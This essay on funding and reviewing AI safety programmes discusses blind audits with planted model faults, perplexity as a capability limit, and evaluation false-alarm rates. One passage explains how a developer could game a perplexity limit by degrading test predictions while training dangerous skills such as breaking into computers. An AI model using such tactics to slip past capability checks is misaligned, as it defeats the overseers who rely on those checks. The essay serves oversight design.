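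Four teams are too few to show which method made the difference. The exercise is valuable because somebody knew the right answer, so the organisers could check whether the auditors had succeeded. A funder could commission the same kind of test every year. An outside group would plant faults in some models but not others, and the programme would have to identify the faulty ones.

ARIA's version of this, in which the red team sees the builders' work and then attacks it, takes one week in every eight and costs £2–3 million of the £20 million (10–15%). A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident, so a good score is only moderate evidence that a tool would catch a real problem.

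Much safety research has no right answer to check against, so funders have to rely on expert judgement, which can favour insiders. The field is small, and the people best able to assess a proposal have often worked with the applicants. Resolution reported that its $160 million grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. That is impressively fast, and the funder may well have been right, but an unknown group would have had little chance of winning that much trust in the same time.

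At UK AISI, a research sponsor helped each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal, and a panel independent of the sponsors then assessed it. A programme could go further by including reviewers from neighbouring fields and asking every reviewer to record what they expect each project to achieve. After a few years, it would know whose forecasts had been accurate. Hiding applicants' names would help less, since specialists can usually guess who wrote a proposal. Blind tests are the best protection where possible, because a team can prove itself by finding a planted fault even if nobody knows its work.

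### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 two AI companies disagreed about a measure that everyone would know in advance. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only if it showed that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

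Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the probabilities for three words were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A lower number means better prediction. (Real models predict pieces of words, so a fair comparison also has to allow for how each model divides up the text.)

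The measure has real attractions. It is cheap to calculate, needs no human judges, and has generally fallen as models have become more capable.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

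A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use reinforcement learning to make the model better at tasks such as breaking into computers. The model would become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. The company could even train the model to predict the test passages slightly worse.

The PSI's centres had a reason to push their number up, whereas these companies would have a reason to keep theirs from looking too good. The result would be similar, because in both cases people can change the number without changing what it is meant to measure. Kaplan works for a company the limit would restrict, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting him, and it seems right for any limit with serious consequences. Perplexity could still be useful alongside other measurements, especially if outside testers chose the passages after the company finished training.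 That would prevent some of the gaming, but not the shift to reinforcement learning.

### Pay for distribution from the start

The PSI opened its materials repository and online knowledgebase years after it produced its first structures, and both were still behind when reviewers assessed the PSI. When a safety programme hires researchers, it should also hire people to write documentation, help users with installation and fix what breaks.

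ARIA has written some of this into its terms. It keeps a network of infrastructure operators and other likely users who can comment on what a component needs to do. If a team has taken no steps towards deployment or sale within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or make the team release the software openly. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs in any case, so that others can check them.

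Distribution takes money away from research, and in the first year there may be little to distribute. A bigger worry is that the programme could spread a bad product. If several companies adopt a weak safety test, it may reassure them for years, and its adoption figures will look excellent. It makes sense to begin with two or three users who work closely with the engineers, and to pay for a wide release only after the product has passed a blind test.

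### Judge the tools separately

The PSI produced its popular methods and its disputed structures together, so supporters could point to the methods when critics attacked the structures, and NIGMS had no clear way to keep the methods work while ending the structure work. A safety programme should give its tools their own budget, goals and review.

ARIA makes a similar division in Safeguarded AI, which has one area for tools and another for applications. ARIA told applicants for the cybersecurity funding that it did not want "pure tooling projects". According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's theorists are meant to produce a single document, about as long as a dissertation, that defines the mathematical languages the rest of the programme will use. With only one document to produce, they can't inflate a count, but only the people who build on the document can show whether it was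 worth writing.

For a software tool, the simplest test is to give the same task to engineers with and without it and compare how long they take and how many mistakes they make. Another is to check whether anyone not paid by the programme still uses it after six months.

However, too sharp a division could do harm. The PSI's tools were good partly because its centres tried them on thousands of proteins, and engineers who never use their own tools tend to build worse ones. The accounts should be separate, but the same people can work on both.

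### Give outsiders the power to stop it

The 2007 panel reported seven years after the PSI began and could only advise. An outside review is more useful if it comes early and if funding for the next stage depends on its findings. The reviewers should have no grants from the programme they review, and should hear from people who looked at its products and decided not to use them.

ARIA's 2025 cancellation shows that insiders can sometimes do this faster. A few people made the decision in a couple of conversations, and events have so far supported it. Less than a year later, Claude, a general-purpose model, wrote the security proofs for 123 libraries. But few directors volunteer to abandon part of their own programme, and the PSI's advisers were much happier with the PSI than the outside panel was. A programme therefore needs a review that works even when its leaders are attached to the plan.

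Good engineers may not leave secure jobs for a project that could be closed in a year. ARIA's software teams accepted that risk. A funder could reduce the risk by guaranteeing salaries for six months after any decision to stop.

The harder objection is that value may come late. Reviewers in 2007 could not have taken AlphaFold into account, and an annual review of a safety programme might end the work that would have mattered most. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, Ammann writes that if the programme succeeds, its most consequential applications will be ones that other people build after it has ended. She may be right, but reviewers cannot check this before the end of 2027.

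Delay usually does more harm in AI safety than in structural biology, because the outputs become outdated faster. Suppose a safety test loses half its usefulness every year. A test that goes unused for five years would have to start out 32 times as useful to match one that is used immediately. Some tests and many studies of particular models probably do become outdated about that fast. Mathematical theory doesn't, so a programme has more reason to be patient when a theorem goes unused than when a benchmark does.

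Reviewers can also ask for early signs that a programme's work may be useful later. For ARIA's tools, one sign would be that a group outside the programme had built something with them without being asked. Work that is already finished can also remain available after production stops, as the PSI's structures did in the PDB after 2015, at little extra cost, for anyone who found a use for them.

### Two ways to spend forty engineer-years

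The choice of measure can greatly change the result. In an invented example, a programme has 20 engineers for two years to build evaluations, which are tests for dangerous or dishonest behaviour in AI models. Under one plan, they make 200 evaluations, each taking one engineer about ten weeks. Under the other, they make 12 that developers or regulators have asked for, each taking 40 engineer-months.

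Afterwards, an outside group makes 80 copies of a model, plants a different fault in each of 40, and leaves the other 40 unchanged. A set of evaluations gets credit for a fault only if it identifies what is wrong with that copy.

| Measure | 200 quick evaluations | 12 requested evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations finished | 200 | 12 |
| Evaluations used in a real decision within a year | 6 | 8 |
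| Planted faults found, out of 40 | 9 | 18 |
| Sound copies wrongly flagged, out of 40 | 35 | 5 |

Most of these figures are assumptions, but the false-alarm figures can be calculated. Suppose each evaluation wrongly flags a sound model 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 200 evaluations will flag a sound model is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 12 evaluations it is 11%. The engineers could make the 200 evaluations less sensitive, but the evaluations would then miss more real faults. A large set of evaluations can therefore be worse than a small one, even if each evaluation is equally accurate.

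A manager who wanted a single score might compare the plans on the number finished, the number used and the faults found, dividing each plan's result on each measure by the better plan's result and then taking the average. The quick plan would score (1 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3 = 0.75, and the requested plan (0.06 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.69. Without the number finished, the requested plan wins by 1 to 0.63. The number finished changes which plan wins even though it makes up only a third of the score, so it should be left out. It can still appear in the accounts to help explain what the money bought.

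Adoption and the blind test can also rank evaluations differently. Suppose the eight requested evaluations that people used had found only 7 of the 18 faults, and the four that nobody used had found the other 11. A programme that went by adoption alone would drop the four that found most of the faults. The requesters might have rejected those four for a good reason, such as the cost of running them, or because they didn't like the results, so the reviewers would need to ask why.

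The blind test also has to be large enough. With 10 planted faults instead of 40, the same success rates would give about 2 successes against 4 or 5, and a gap that small could easily be due to luck.

Combining the two plans might work better than either alone. The engineers could spend the first six months making 50 quick evaluations and showing them to developers and regulators, some of whom won't know what to ask for until they have seen a few examples. That would leave 30 engineer-years, enough for nine requested evaluations instead of 12.
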